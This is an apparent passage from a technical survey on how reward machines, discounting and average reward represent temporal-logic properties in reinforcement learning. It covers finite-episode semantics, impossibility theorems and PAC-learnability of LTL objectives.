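The telescoping rewards from the previous section avoid both problems. They add up to c(uₙ) − c(u₀), where c(uₙ) is the formula's truth value on the whole episode. On infinite words this worked only if the truth value eventually stopped changing, but an episode ends, and its last truth value determines the sum. Without discounting, a finite reward machine can therefore realise any property of episodes that a finite automaton can recognise.

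### What "regular" refers to

Researchers who say that reward machines have the expressive power of regular languages mean languages of finite words. For any number r, the prefixes after which a given machine emits r form a regular set. Conversely, for any finite collection of disjoint regular sets of prefixes, some machine assigns a different reward to each set.

LTLf cannot describe every regular set because, like LTL, it cannot count modulo two. Camacho and colleagues mention a related logic, linear dynamic logic on finite sequences, which can describe all regular sets.

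Reward machines for finite episodes cannot express properties about what happens infinitely often. Suppose two robots behave identically throughout an episode, but afterwards one would keep returning to the depot and the other would never go back. They receive the same rewards, although only the first would satisfy GF d, which requires visiting the depot infinitely often.

### Why GF d and FG d mean the same on an episode

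Let n be the last step of an episode. GF d requires that, for every step, a depot visit occurs at that step or later. No steps follow n, so d must hold at n. If it does, that visit also satisfies the requirement for every earlier step.

FG d requires d to hold from some step until the end, so d must hold at the last step, n. Conversely, if d holds at step n, then it holds from step n until the end, which satisfies FG d. Both formulas therefore mean only that the robot is at the depot at the last step.

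| Episode | F d | G d | GF d | FG d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {d}, {d}, {d}, {d}, ∅ | True | False | False | False |
| ∅, ∅, ∅, ∅, {d} | True | False | True | True |
| {d}, ∅, {d}, ∅, {d} | True | False | True | True |

The first robot violates both formulas because it leaves the depot only at the last step, while the second satisfies both because it arrives only at the last step. The columns for F d and G d show that safety and guarantee remain distinct. The reactivity formula GF d ∧ FG ¬h reduces to "the robot ends the episode at the depot and not in a hazard".

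The same happens for any past formula p, because GF p and FG p both hold exactly when p holds at the last step. Manna and Pnueli's operators R(Φ) and P(Φ) both become the condition that the whole episode belongs to Φ.

Camacho and colleagues' construction therefore turns GF d and FG d into the same reward machine, which emits 1 at every step the robot spends at the depot. As the first section showed, a robot that acts optimally under this machine can violate GF d even when it could keep visiting a depot forever. With telescoping rewards and an episode of known length, the robot only has to reach the depot in time for the last step.

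### A "persistence" goal in practice

Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, use FG formulas to train agents on finite episodes. They want to make rewards less sparse, because a machine that only distinguishes true from false often gives no reward until the agent completes the task. They therefore use a version of LTLf in which labels and formulas take values between 0 and 1. "Not" turns x into 1 − x, "and" takes the minimum, F takes the maximum over the remaining steps, and G takes the minimum over those steps.

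In this version too, GF d and FG d have the same value, which is the value of d at the last step. GF d takes the maximum of d from each step onward, then the minimum of those maxima. Every maximum includes the last step, so none is smaller than the last value of d, and the maximum from the last step onward equals it. FG d is a maximum of minima, so the same argument applies with minimum and maximum swapped. Adalat and Belardinelli note this in their appendix, and their reward monitors compute both formulas by storing only the latest value.

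One of their tasks is Cartpole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The specification gives weight 2 to FG *reach_goal* and weight 4 to G *balanced*. The value of *reach_goal* grows with the cart's position, and the value of *balanced* falls as the pole tilts. For FG *reach_goal*, the monitor rewards the cart's current position at each step, which gives the agent a reason to stay near the goal. They describe this formula as a persistence property that stops the cart from slipping back, but GF *reach_goal*, which doesn't require the cart to stay, would produce the same rewards.

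Their specification for Taxi, in which an agent drives a passenger across a grid, uses the two patterns interchangeably. It gives weight −50 to GF *hit_wall*, and one version gives weight −25 to an FG formula about dropping the passenger in the wrong place. On infinite words, the first formula would mean that the agent hits walls infinitely often, and the second that it makes the drop-off mistake at every step from some point on. Here, both act as penalties for what the agent has just done.

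The monitors store running minima and maxima in registers, so the number of monitor states grows only linearly with the formula. But the product that Adalat and Belardinelli define contains the monitor's state but not its registers. For F d, the register records the closest the robot has come to satisfying d, and later rewards depend on it. Two histories can therefore reach the same product state and earn different rewards afterwards, which undermines Adalat and Belardinelli's theorem that a memoryless policy on the product is enough. Adding the registers to the state would solve this but enlarge the product.

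The experiments compared three kinds of reward in twelve environments: hand-written rewards, a Boolean monitor and a quantitative monitor. In the first six environments in the table, the agents learned by proximal policy optimisation, a method for neural networks, with 10 runs each. In the other six, they used tabular Q-learning, with 500 runs each. The table shows task completion at the last step of an episode, averaged over all training episodes.

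| Environment | Hand-written | Boolean | Quantitative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Cartpole | 44.7% | 30.9% | 33.3% |
| Mountain Car | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| Bipedal Walker | 16.8% | 7.4% | 14.4% |
| Lunar Lander | 57.5% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |
| Cliff Walking | 85.3% | 84.4% | 85.0% |
| Taxi | 71.2% | 46.5% | 52.8% |
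| Island Navigation | 96.8% | 76.4% | 76.7% |
| Conveyor Belt | 61.0% | 27.1% | 28.7% |
| Sokoban | 50.2% | 52.0% | 53.2% |

The quantitative monitor did better than the Boolean one in every environment except Frozen Lake, but the hand-written rewards scored highest in nine of the twelve environments. In Frozen Lake, the two monitors used the same formulas and the same true-or-false labels, so the difference of 3.2 percentage points cannot come from one monitor having richer information.

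The largest gap is in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing a two-part arm up to a target height. This gap is also hard to interpret, because the quantitative specification rewards upward speed and gives the goal a weight of 50, while the Boolean one ignores speed and gives the goal a weight of 10. In Cartpole, task completion is the average of *reach_goal* and *balanced*. The quantitative monitor rewards these same two quantities, so the measure may favour it over the Boolean one. The experiments suggest that graded rewards often help agents learn, but they do not test persistence, because the score depends only on the last step.

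Another remedy for sparse rewards leaves the specification unchanged. Camacho and colleagues add "shaping" rewards computed from the value of each machine state. In their coffee task with γ = 0.9, these add exactly 0.9 to the discounted total of every run, so the ranking of policies stays the same. A robot that breaks a decoration on its first step earns 0.9 at once, a robot that never does anything earns the same total in the long run, and a robot that delivers the coffee earns more. Shaping sped up learning in two grid worlds but not in a continuous environment where the agent used neural networks.

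### Putting the quantifier back

LTLf+, introduced in the second section, adds the quantifier over prefixes that the collapse removes. For example, the LTLf formula Φ = F(d ∧ X false) means that d holds at the last step. On infinite words, ∀Φ, ∃Φ, ∀∃Φ and ∃∀Φ are then equivalent to G d, F d, GF d and FG d, respectively, so recurrence and persistence are distinct again. Designers can combine such formulas with "and", "or" and "not". De Giacomo and colleagues report that LTLf+ expresses exactly the same properties as LTL. Formulas that use only ∀ and ∃, without ∀∃ or ∃∀, express exactly the obligation properties.

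In their 2026 paper on this obligation fragment, De Giacomo and colleagues build a deterministic weak automaton from the finite automata of the LTLf parts. They convert each of these automata much as the third section described for safety and guarantee properties, then run the converted automata side by side and use the formula's "and", "or" and "not" to decide which combined states are accepting. The size of the resulting automaton is at most doubly exponential in the length of the formula, as it is for LTLf, and the telescoping rewards apply to it directly.

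The paper is about synthesis, not reinforcement learning. The researchers compared four ways of solving the game between the controller and its environment:

- a standard algorithm for Büchi games
- a standard algorithm for co-Büchi games
- a new algorithm that alternates between two simpler goals, staying in accepting states and reaching positions already known to be winning
- an algorithm that solves one strongly connected component at a time.

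The last is the linear-time method from the previous section, while the new algorithm takes quadratic time in the worst case. The comparison also included an existing solver for all of LTLf+ and, where possible, one for LTLf. The tests ran on a laptop with a limit of ten minutes per problem.

In the first test, the controller has to drive a binary counter to its maximum. The original version requires the counter to increase infinitely often, which is a recurrence property, so the test was changed to require an increase at every step. The new formula is GF(*add* ∧ X false) under the quantifier ∀. Although it contains GF, the formula means only that the last step of a prefix is an increase. The quantifier ∀ applies this to every prefix, so every step must be an increase. All the solvers took nearly the same time on this test because building the automata took much longer than solving the game.

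The other tests combined many small conditions. The linear-time algorithm generally did worst, which the researchers attribute mainly to their software. The software stores transitions in separate pieces, and finding the components required merging these pieces into one structure, which often became too large. On formulas of the form "if a ever holds, then e holds at some time", the Büchi-based methods clearly outperformed the solver for full LTLf+.

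On one family of conjunctions, the new methods were faster than the LTLf solver and solved more problems. The researchers suspected that this was because the new methods handled each condition separately. When the researchers put all the conditions under a single ∃, the advantage disappeared. The formulas are small and artificial, and a controller exists for each. The results support the paper's claim that obligations on infinite words can be handled with little more computation than LTLf on finite ones, but they do not show how the methods perform on large practical specifications.

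### Stacks, counters and stored values

*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives reward machines more memory by adding a stack. A transition can depend on the stack's top symbol as well as on the machine's state and the input, and can replace that symbol with others. The machine can check that a robot picks up some number of parcels and then delivers exactly as many, by adding a symbol for each pick-up and removing one for each delivery. No finite automaton can do this for every number of parcels.

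Counting reward automata use counters, and according to Alechina and Logan, two counters are enough to represent anything a Turing machine can. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a program-monitoring language that can store observed values and refer to them later.

In one experiment, an agent on a grid reads a number N from 1 to 10 at the letter A, then has to visit B, then C, and then D exactly N times. The monitoring language stores N as a variable, and the agent using it learned the task for every N tested. With counting automata, the agent learned the task only up to N = 3, because the researchers had defined no events for larger numbers. Within that range, the agent learned faster with one of the two counting methods than with the monitoring language.

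A finite automaton would be enough for this experiment, since N is at most 10. More generally, if episodes have a maximum length, there are only finitely many possible episodes, and every finite set of words is regular. Extra memory then makes the machine shorter to write down but no more expressive. In an example from Donnelly and colleagues, the next step of a task depends on whether the agent has seen A at least M times. An ordinary reward machine needs a number of branches proportional to M, while their specification has the same size for every M. When episodes have no maximum length, the monitor can have infinitely many states, and tabular learning algorithms lose their guarantee of convergence.

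On infinite words, a stack or a counter adds new properties, but many of them belong to the same classes as before. For example, "the robot has never delivered more parcels than it has picked up" is a safety property because it equals A(Φ) for a set Φ of finite words, and Manna and Pnueli's definition does not require Φ to be regular. A machine with one counter realises this property by emitting −1 at the first violation, but no finite reward machine can realise it.

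A counter also lets a machine express properties slightly beyond the obligation class. For the counting property from the second section, one counter is enough to store how many b's the machine still has to count, and the machine can emit +1 or −1 whenever the count changes between odd and even.

Adding memory cannot extend this to GF d or FG d, because the proof in the previous section also covers machines with infinitely many states. Donnelly and colleagues' monitors have two final verdicts, "true" and "false", and two provisional ones, "currently true" and "currently false". If the robot visits the depot every tenth step, a monitor that checks whether the last step was at the depot switches between the two provisional verdicts for ever.

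## Why do discounted and average rewards misrepresent temporal properties?

If a run never ends, its total reward may be infinite or never settle on a value, so reinforcement learning algorithms for such runs usually maximise a discounted return or the average reward per step. Discounting makes the return depend almost entirely on the beginning of the run, whereas no finite beginning affects the average. Few temporal properties weight the steps of a run in either way, so the policy with the highest return or average can do badly at satisfying the property.

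### Discounted returns are continuous

Suppose a reward machine emits rewards between r_min and r_max, and two words agree on their first n letters. The machine is deterministic, so its first n rewards are the same on both words. At any later step k, the two rewards differ by at most r_max − r_min, and discounting multiplies this difference by γᵏ. The two returns therefore differ by at most

(γⁿ + γⁿ⁺¹ + γⁿ⁺² + …)(r_max − r_min) = γⁿ(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ).

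With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, and n = 1,000, the bound is about 0.004, while returns can reach 100. The return is almost the same whether the robot spends every step after the thousandth at the depot or never goes there again.

In their work on continuous objectives, Yang and colleagues call a function from words to numbers uniformly continuous if, for every ε > 0, there is a horizon H such that any two words that agree on their first H steps have values within ε of each other. The bound above shows that every discounted reward machine has this property. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (2023) uses the same condition to define a "discounting" function, without referring to rewards or a discount factor.

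The truth value of a property, by contrast, is either 0 or 1. Suppose a machine's discounted return equals a on every word with the property and a different number b on every word without it. For large enough n, the bound is smaller than the distance between a and b. Two words that agree on their first n letters must then have the same return, so either both have the property or both lack it, which means the property has horizon n. Only fixed-horizon properties can therefore match a discounted return exactly, which excludes even F d and G ¬h.

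Every fixed-horizon property has a matching reward machine. It records the first H letters and then emits a single reward, which is γ^−(H−1) if the property holds and 0 if not. The reward arrives at step H − 1, so discounting reduces it to 1. Jothimurugan and colleagues use a reward of 1 instead, which multiplies every policy's score by the same power of γ and leaves the ranking unchanged.

For F d, the obvious machine emits 1 at the first depot visit, so a first visit at step t gives a return of γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, this is 0.37 for a visit at step 100 and 0.00004 for a visit at step 1,000. A robot that never reaches the depot gets 0, so a very late success gets almost the same return as a failure.

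For F d ∧ G ¬h, discounting can rank a word that violates the property above one that satisfies it. Without discounting, the telescoping rewards realise this property by giving +1 for reaching the depot safely and −1 for a hazard after that. Suppose one robot reaches the depot at step 1 and meets a hazard at step 50, while another reaches the depot at step 100 and never meets a hazard. With γ = 0.99, the first return is 0.99 − 0.605 = 0.385 and the second is 0.366, although only the second robot satisfies the property.

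### Thresholds on the return

A weaker requirement is that some threshold on the return separates the words with the property from all others. Some safety and guarantee properties meet this requirement. If a machine emits −1 at the first hazard, the return is at least 0 exactly on the words that satisfy G ¬h. If it emits 1 at the first depot visit, the return is above 0 exactly on the words that satisfy F d.

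A single threshold can define only safety and guarantee properties. If a word's return is below θ, then for large enough n the continuity bound is smaller than the gap, so every word with the same first n letters also has a return below θ. A finite prefix is therefore enough to show that the return is too low, which makes "return at least θ" a safety property. Reversing the inequalities shows that "return above θ" is a guarantee property. *On Satisficing in Quantitative Games* (Bansal, Chatterjee and Vardi, 2021) states both results for every discount factor.

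GF d and FG d are neither safety nor guarantee properties, so no threshold on a discounted return defines either of them. Combining finitely many thresholds with "and", "or" and "not" does not help, because the result is a Boolean combination of safety and guarantee properties, and so an obligation property, which neither GF d nor FG d is.

*Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* describes the same limit in terms of refuting claims about a word's value. It calls a function safe if, for every false claim that a word's value is at least v, some finite prefix of the word refutes the claim. A function is co-safe if the same holds for "at most v". A function into the real numbers is both safe and co-safe exactly when it is continuous, so discounted returns are both. The truth value of F d is co-safe but not safe, because if a robot never reaches the depot, no finite prefix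 refutes the claim that it will.

A threshold can also define a property that no finite automaton recognises. Bansal and colleagues compare the discounted sum of a sequence of bounded whole-number rewards with a fixed rational threshold. They show that a finite automaton can make this comparison only if 1/γ is a whole number, as it is for γ = 1/2. The automaton stores the difference between the sum so far and the corresponding part of the threshold, and multiplies it by 1/γ at each step so that new rewards can be added at face value. Once the difference is large enough, later rewards cannot reverse the result, so the automaton only has to track smaller differences. If 1/γ is a whole number, these are finitely many whole numbers. With γ = 0.9 or 0.99, there are infinitely many differences to track, even though the comparison still defines a safety or guarantee property.

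### How discounting changes the choice of policy

A learning agent normally maximises its expected return, not the probability that the return passes a threshold. Suppose one policy reaches the depot at step 10 with certainty, while another reaches it at step 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise never does. The first policy is better for F d because it always reaches the depot. But if the machine emits 1 on arrival, the expected discounted returns are γ¹⁰ and 0.9γ, so the agent prefers the second policy when γ is below about 0.988.

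| γ | Certain arrival at step 10 | Arrival at step 1 with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.349 | 0.810 |
| 0.98 | 0.817 | 0.882 |
| 0.99 | 0.904 | 0.891 |
| 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.899 |

The better policy has the higher return only if γ⁹ > 0.9, so γ must exceed about 0.988. This threshold rises to about 0.9989 if the certain arrival comes at step 100 instead of step 10, or if it stays at step 10 but the faster policy succeeds with probability 0.99 instead of 0.9.

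With discounted rewards, an agent can gain by postponing the violation of a safety property. Suppose the machine emits −1 at the first hazard and γ = 0.99. A policy that always meets its first hazard at step 100 has an expected return of −0.366. A policy that meets a hazard at step 1 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never meets one, has an expected return of −0.495. The agent therefore prefers the policy that always violates G ¬h.

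### Some discount factor works for each environment, but none works for all

In any one finite MDP, a discount factor close enough to 1 corrects the ranking for F d. An agent that maximises a discounted return in the product need only consider the finitely many policies that choose one fixed action in each product state. As γ approaches 1, the expected return of each such policy approaches its probability of reaching the depot. Let δ be the difference between the highest of these probabilities and the next highest. Once every policy's return is within δ/2 of its probability, a policy with the highest return also has the highest probability. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* uses the same gap in a proof about recurrence, with a more elaborate reward system.

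How close to 1 the discount factor must be depends on δ and on how long the policies take to succeed. Both depend on the transition probabilities, which the agent does not know. In the four-state example from the first section, where ε is the chance of reaching the goal at each step from the waiting state, the worse policy has the higher return whenever

ε < (1 − γ)/γ.

For γ = 0.99, this happens when ε is below about 0.0101, and for γ = 0.999, when ε is below about 0.001. If the designer fixes γ first, some environment has an ε below the threshold. Choosing γ afterwards would require a lower bound on ε.

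The argument for a single MDP also relies on having finitely many policies to compare. In a partially observable MDP, the agent has only incomplete information about the current state, so its best action can depend on the entire history, and there are infinitely many policies. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) proves an approximate version for safety in this setting. For a suitable γ, a policy stays safe with probability above α − ε if its expected discounted return plus 1 exceeds α.

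Even within one finite MDP, raising γ towards 1 may not correct the ranking of policies if the average reward per step ranks them wrongly. Le and colleagues recall that every finite MDP has a Blackwell optimal policy, which is a memoryless policy that is optimal for all discount factors above some value. Such a policy also maximises the average reward per step.

### Average reward

The average reward of an infinite run is the limit of (r₀ + … + rₜ₋₁)/t as t grows. If this limit does not exist, researchers usually take the lower limit of the expected averages. Any finite number of rewards has no effect on the limit, so the average avoids discounting's problem with F d. A machine can emit 1 at every step from the first depot visit, making the average 1 if the robot ever arrives and 0 if it does not, however long the journey takes. For G ¬h, the machine emits 1 at every step until the first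 hazard and 0 afterwards.

Alur and colleagues use these two machines to show that average reward has an optimality-preserving translation for reachability and safety specifications. The machines read only labels, and they work in every finite MDP because the expected average equals the satisfaction probability. The same idea extends to every obligation property that a finite automaton can recognise. At each step, the machine emits 1 if the deterministic weak automaton is in an accepting state and 0 otherwise. This reward eventually stops changing, so its average converges to 1 if the run satisfies the property and to 0 if it doesn't.

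For GF d, the verdict may never settle, and the average reward then measures how often the robot visits the depot. Suppose the robot must choose between two wings and receives a reward of 1 for each depot visit. In the east wing, one random event at the entrance determines whether the robot spends every step at the depot or never reaches it, each with probability 1/2. In the west wing, the robot always visits the depot every tenth step. The expected average reward is 0.5 in the east wing and 0.1 in the west wing, so the robot chooses the east wing, even though it satisfies GF d with probability 1/2 there and would satisfy it with probability 1 in the west wing.

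With this reward, discounting gives the wrong ranking for every γ. If the visits in the west wing come at steps 9, 19, 29 and so on, the return there is γ⁹/(1 − γ¹⁰). The expected return in the east wing is 0.5/(1 − γ), which is at least five times as large.

A different machine can correct this mistake by emitting 1 whenever the robot has been at the depot within the last ten steps. The averages then become 0.5 for the east wing and 1 for the west wing. But if the robot visits the depot only every hundredth step in the west wing, the average there falls to 0.1 and the ranking is wrong again. A machine with a longer memory fails when the visits are even rarer. For any fixed memory length, if the visits come at steps 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, the average tends to 0, as it does for a robot that never visits the depot.

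Persistence leads to the opposite mistake. Suppose a machine emits 1 for each step at the depot. A policy that is away from the depot on every hundredth step always violates FG d, but its average reward is 0.99. Another policy stays at the depot forever with probability 0.9 and otherwise never gets there. It satisfies FG d with probability 0.9, but its expected average reward is lower, at 0.9.

### The impossibility theorem for discounted rewards

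These examples show that particular machines fail. Alur and colleagues prove that for some specifications no machine works, under certain conditions on what the designer knows. In their theorem on discounted rewards, the designer knows the environment's states, actions, initial state and labels, and only the transition probabilities are unknown. The designer must choose the machine and a γ below 1 using only this knowledge. The machine may read states and actions as well as labels.

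The theorem states that there is a set of states, actions and labels for which every such choice fails on F d. For each machine and each γ, some transition probabilities make a policy optimal for the discounted rewards but not for F d. The proof does not rely on the machine having finitely many states, so the theorem also covers bounded rewards that depend on the whole history. Alur and colleagues note that a small change to the proof covers safety specifications.

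The proof uses continuity and the fact that the designer does not know the probabilities. For example, the robot can take a shortcut to the depot or enter a waiting room.

1. Suppose that the shortcut always works and that the robot can never leave the waiting room. Only the shortcut satisfies F d, so the machine must give it a higher return than waiting for ever, by some margin.
2. Now let the robot move from the waiting room to the depot with a tiny probability at each step. A robot that waits now reaches the depot with probability 1, but usually only after a very long time. By continuity, its expected return stays close to the return for waiting for ever.
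3. Let the shortcut fail with a tiny probability too. Its expected return falls only slightly.

If both probabilities are small enough, the shortcut still has the higher return. But it now satisfies F d with probability slightly below 1, while waiting satisfies it with probability 1. The machine and γ stay the same because the designer had to choose them before knowing the probabilities.

The theorem requires γ to be below 1, so it does not apply to the undiscounted rewards for obligations. It also does not apply when the designer can choose γ after learning the transition probabilities.

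### The impossibility theorem for average rewards

F d and G ¬h have translations to average reward, so Alur and colleagues consider GF d instead. They prove that no finite reward machine that reads only labels preserves optimality for GF d in every MDP. The designer knows less here than in the discounted case, because the states and actions can also change after the designer builds the machine.

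For the proof, we scale the machine's rewards to lie between 0 and 1. If the machine reads {d} forever, it eventually repeats a cycle of states, which we call a visiting cycle. It also eventually repeats a cycle if it reads ∅ forever, and we call this an absent cycle.

1. Every visiting cycle must have a higher average reward than every absent cycle. Otherwise, an environment could offer the robot a choice between one of each, and an optimal robot could choose never to visit the depot. The machine has finitely many such cycles, so the smallest difference between their averages is some ε > 0.
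2. Choose an absent cycle that the machine can return to after reading one {d}. Send the machine round this cycle m times, let it read {d}, bring it back to the start of the cycle, and repeat this for ever. The word satisfies GF d. If m is large, its average is at most ε/2 above that of the absent cycle.
3. Build an environment with two actions. The first leads to a visiting cycle with probability p and otherwise to a place with no depot. The second leads with certainty to the word from step 2.

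For p close enough to 1, the first action has the higher average reward, although it satisfies GF d with probability p and the second action satisfies it with probability 1. A similar argument works for FG d, using a word on which the robot is nearly always at the depot but leaves it infinitely often.

Step 2 works only if the environment is large compared with the machine, because m depends on the machine's rewards. Alur and colleagues therefore left open whether a designer who knows the states and actions could build a suitable machine for each environment. The translation by Le and colleagues, mentioned in the first section, shows that they can for every ω-regular property, but the machine can be exponentially large. If the designer also knows which transitions have non-zero probability, a machine with one more state than the property's deterministic Rabin automaton is enough.

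### Changing the environment as well as the rewards

A designer can also add states or actions to the environment before attaching rewards, as the product already does. Alur and colleagues define a general class of such constructions, called step-wise sampling-based reductions. A reduction turns the original environment into a new one that the agent can simulate without knowing any transition probabilities. Each step in the new environment takes at most one step in the original, and the reduction translates every policy in the new environment back into a policy in the original.

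Several published reductions convert LTL specifications into rewards correctly if a parameter, such as the discount factor, is close enough to 1. Alur and colleagues point out that the required value again depends on the unknown transition probabilities. The section on rewards for the higher classes covers these reductions.

Alur and colleagues also prove a limit on what such reductions can guarantee for nearly optimal policies. They call a reduction robust if, for every ε > 0, there is an ε′ > 0 such that every policy within ε′ of the best in the new environment translates into a policy within ε of the best in the original. They call an objective robust if a small enough error in the transition probabilities cannot make a bad policy look optimal. That is, for each MDP and each ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that, if every probability changes by at most δ, any policy that is optimal after the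 change is within ε of the best in the original MDP. Discounted reward is robust in this sense.

Safety is not robust, because changing a transition probability by one in a million can reverse which policy is best. In an example with the same structure as theirs, a robot is in a corridor where each step is safe with probability p and otherwise leads to a hazard. The robot can instead go through a door that leads to a hazard with probability p and otherwise to a permanently safe room. If p = 1, staying in the corridor satisfies G ¬h with probability 1 and using the door satisfies it with probability 0. If p = 0.999999, a robot that stays in the corridor eventually meets a hazard with probability 1, so the best policy is to use the door, which is safe with probability 0.000001.

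With γ = 0.99 and a reward of −1 at the first hazard, a robot in the second environment stays in the corridor, because its expected return is about −0.0001 there and about −0.99 if it chooses the door. The corridor is the wrong choice for G ¬h, since a run that reaches a hazard violates the property no matter how long it was safe beforehand. Many designers would still prefer the corridor, because the robot stays safe there for a million steps on average.

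The theorem states that no robust step-wise sampling-based reduction can turn every safety task into a task with a robust objective and at least one optimal policy. This rules out discounted rewards as the target. The proof compares the two versions of an environment like the corridor:

1. The reduction does not know the transition probabilities, so it makes the same changes to both versions and attaches the same rewards. The two new environments then differ as little as the original ones.
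2. Because the new objective is robust, a policy that is optimal in one new environment is nearly optimal in the other.
3. Because the reduction is robust, that policy translates into one that is optimal for safety in one original environment and nearly optimal in the other. But no policy is good in both.

The average-reward machines for safety and reachability are consistent with this theorem because average reward, like the properties it represents, is not robust to tiny changes in probability. Alur and colleagues left open whether a robust reduction to discounted rewards exists if one step of the new environment may take an unlimited number of steps in the original. They note that even if one exists, simulating the new environment could be very inefficient.

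## What does an infinite horizon cost in planning and learning?

An agent can also maximise the satisfaction probability without first converting the property into rewards. If it knows the MDP's transition probabilities, it can compute an optimal policy for any ω-regular property in finite time. If it has to learn from samples, no number of samples fixed in advance ensures a good policy, except for fixed-horizon properties. Learning is therefore already hard for properties that are safety but not guarantee, or guarantee but not safety, even though reward machines can realise every property up to obligation exactly.

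### Planning in a known environment

For a recurrence property, planning takes four steps:

1. Form the product of the MDP and a deterministic Büchi automaton for the property.
2. Find the product's maximal end components, which are the end components that no larger one contains.
3. Mark the components that contain an accepting state.
4. Find a policy that maximises the probability of reaching a marked component and then keeps visiting an accepting state there.

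A run settles in an end component with probability 1, so it can succeed only in a marked one. Conversely, Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, point out that if a robot inside a maximal end component chooses at random among the actions that keep it there, it visits every state of the component infinitely often with probability 1.

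Take GF d in a building with four rooms, where d holds only at the depot and the robot starts in the hall.

| Room | Action | Next room |
|---|---|---|
| Hall | Wait | Hall |
| Hall | Lift | Corridor (0.8) or cellar (0.2) |
| Hall | Ramp | Corridor (0.09), hall (0.9) or cellar (0.01) |
| Corridor | Rest | Corridor |
| Corridor | Enter | Depot |
| Depot | Leave | Corridor |
| Cellar | Wait | Cellar |

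The robot's current room determines the state of the two-state automaton for GF d, so the product has four reachable states, one per room, and only the depot's is accepting. The product has three maximal end components: the hall with "wait", the cellar with "wait", and the corridor and depot with "rest", "enter" and "leave". Only the last contains the depot, so the task reduces to reaching the corridor.

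The lift takes the robot to the corridor with probability 0.8. If the robot instead takes the ramp until it leaves the hall, its probability v of reaching the corridor satisfies v = 0.09 + 0.9v, so v = 0.9. The ramp is therefore better, although it takes ten steps on average. Once in the corridor, the robot has to keep entering the depot, because if it always rests, it stays in the right component but violates GF d.

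The "wait" action causes a problem for algorithms that compute v by repeated updates. The equation for the best value in the hall is

v = max(v, 0.8, 0.09 + 0.9v),

where the first term comes from waiting. Every v from 0.9 to 1 solves it, so an algorithm that starts from an upper estimate of 1 never improves on that estimate. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, use a standard remedy, which merges each maximal end component into a single state. If the component contains no target, staying in it for ever has value 0. The first term then disappears and the estimate falls to 0.9.

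Persistence needs a different second step, because the end component that contains the depot also contains the corridor, where d does not hold. For FG d, one deletes every state where d does not hold and looks for end components among the remaining states. Here only the depot remains, and its only action leads out of it, so the best satisfaction probability is 0. For a Rabin pair (B, G), one deletes the states in B and keeps the remaining end components that contain a state in G.

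Palasamudram and colleagues explain that planning for any ω-regular property means finding the states from which the agent can succeed with probability 1, then maximising the probability of reaching them. The first step depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities, and fast graph algorithms can solve it. Planning for an infinite horizon therefore takes little computation, apart from what the size of the automaton adds.

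But, as with safety in the previous section, a tiny change in a transition probability can change the result completely. Suppose the robot has a one-in-a-billion probability of falling into the cellar each time it leaves the depot. The corridor and depot then no longer form an end component, because the robot cannot keep using them forever. The highest probability of satisfying GF d drops from 0.9 to 0.

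### What a learner is asked to guarantee

A learning agent has to estimate the transition probabilities from samples. In the easiest setting, it has a generative model, which returns a random next state for any state and action the agent chooses. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it can only act from its current state or go back to the start.

Since samples can be misleading, the usual goal is an algorithm that is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), a notion Leslie Valiant introduced for classification in 1984. For any ε > 0 and any δ between 0 and 1, a PAC algorithm takes some number N of samples and outputs a policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, that policy's satisfaction probability must be within ε of the best possible. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, for example, a training run must have at least a 95% chance of producing a policy within 0.1 of the best.

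N may depend on ε, δ, the property, and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, so that the agent can know when to stop. In their paper on the tractability of LTL objectives, Yang and colleagues also require N to grow at most polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ, and the numbers of states and actions. Jothimurugan and colleagues emphasise that the negative results hold for any function of these quantities, not just polynomial ones.

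Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL property is PAC-learnable if and only if it is a fixed-horizon property.

### Two environments that look alike

The proof of the negative half uses two environments that a learner can't tell apart without a rare observation. Both have a target, a pit and a lobby where the agent starts. The agent can't leave the target or the pit once it enters, and the property is F *target*.

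| Action in the lobby | First environment | Second environment |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | Target with probability p, otherwise lobby | Pit with probability p, otherwise lobby |
| a₂ | Pit with probability p, otherwise lobby | Target with probability p, otherwise lobby |

Always choosing the right action satisfies F *target* with probability 1, however small p is, and always choosing the wrong action satisfies it with probability 0.

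1. Under any policy, the agent leaves the lobby eventually with probability 1. The action that takes it out leads to the target in exactly one of the two environments, so the policy's two satisfaction probabilities add up to 1.
2. If ε is below 1/2, no policy can be within ε of the best in both environments. Tossing a coin at every step does not help, because it gives 1/2 in each.
3. As long as the learner has seen no transition out of the lobby, its data are equally likely in both environments. In at least one of them, it therefore outputs a bad policy with probability at least 1/2.
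4. With N samples, the probability of seeing a transition out of the lobby is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N.

In at least one environment, the learner thus fails with probability at least (1 − p)^N/2. To keep this at or below δ, it needs

N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

With p = 10⁻⁶ and N = 100,000, the chance of seeing the decisive transition is at most 0.095, and the learner fails in one of the environments with probability at least 0.45. To reduce the failure probability to 0.1, the learner needs about 1.6 million samples. If p is 10⁻⁹, it needs about 1.6 billion. No N that a designer fixes in advance is large enough for every p.

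A deadline removes the difficulty. If the agent had to reach the target within 1,000 steps and p were 10⁻⁶, even the right action would succeed with probability only about 0.001. Choosing the wrong action would lower the probability of success by at most 0.001, and a learner with ε = 0.01 could ignore the difference. On an infinite horizon, the agent can keep trying until the rare transition happens, so the difference between the actions is the largest possible.

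### From one formula to every formula

Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC algorithm handles all safety specifications, using one specification as a counterexample. Yang and colleagues' theorem covers each formula separately, which is why it can identify exactly which formulas in the hierarchy are PAC-learnable.

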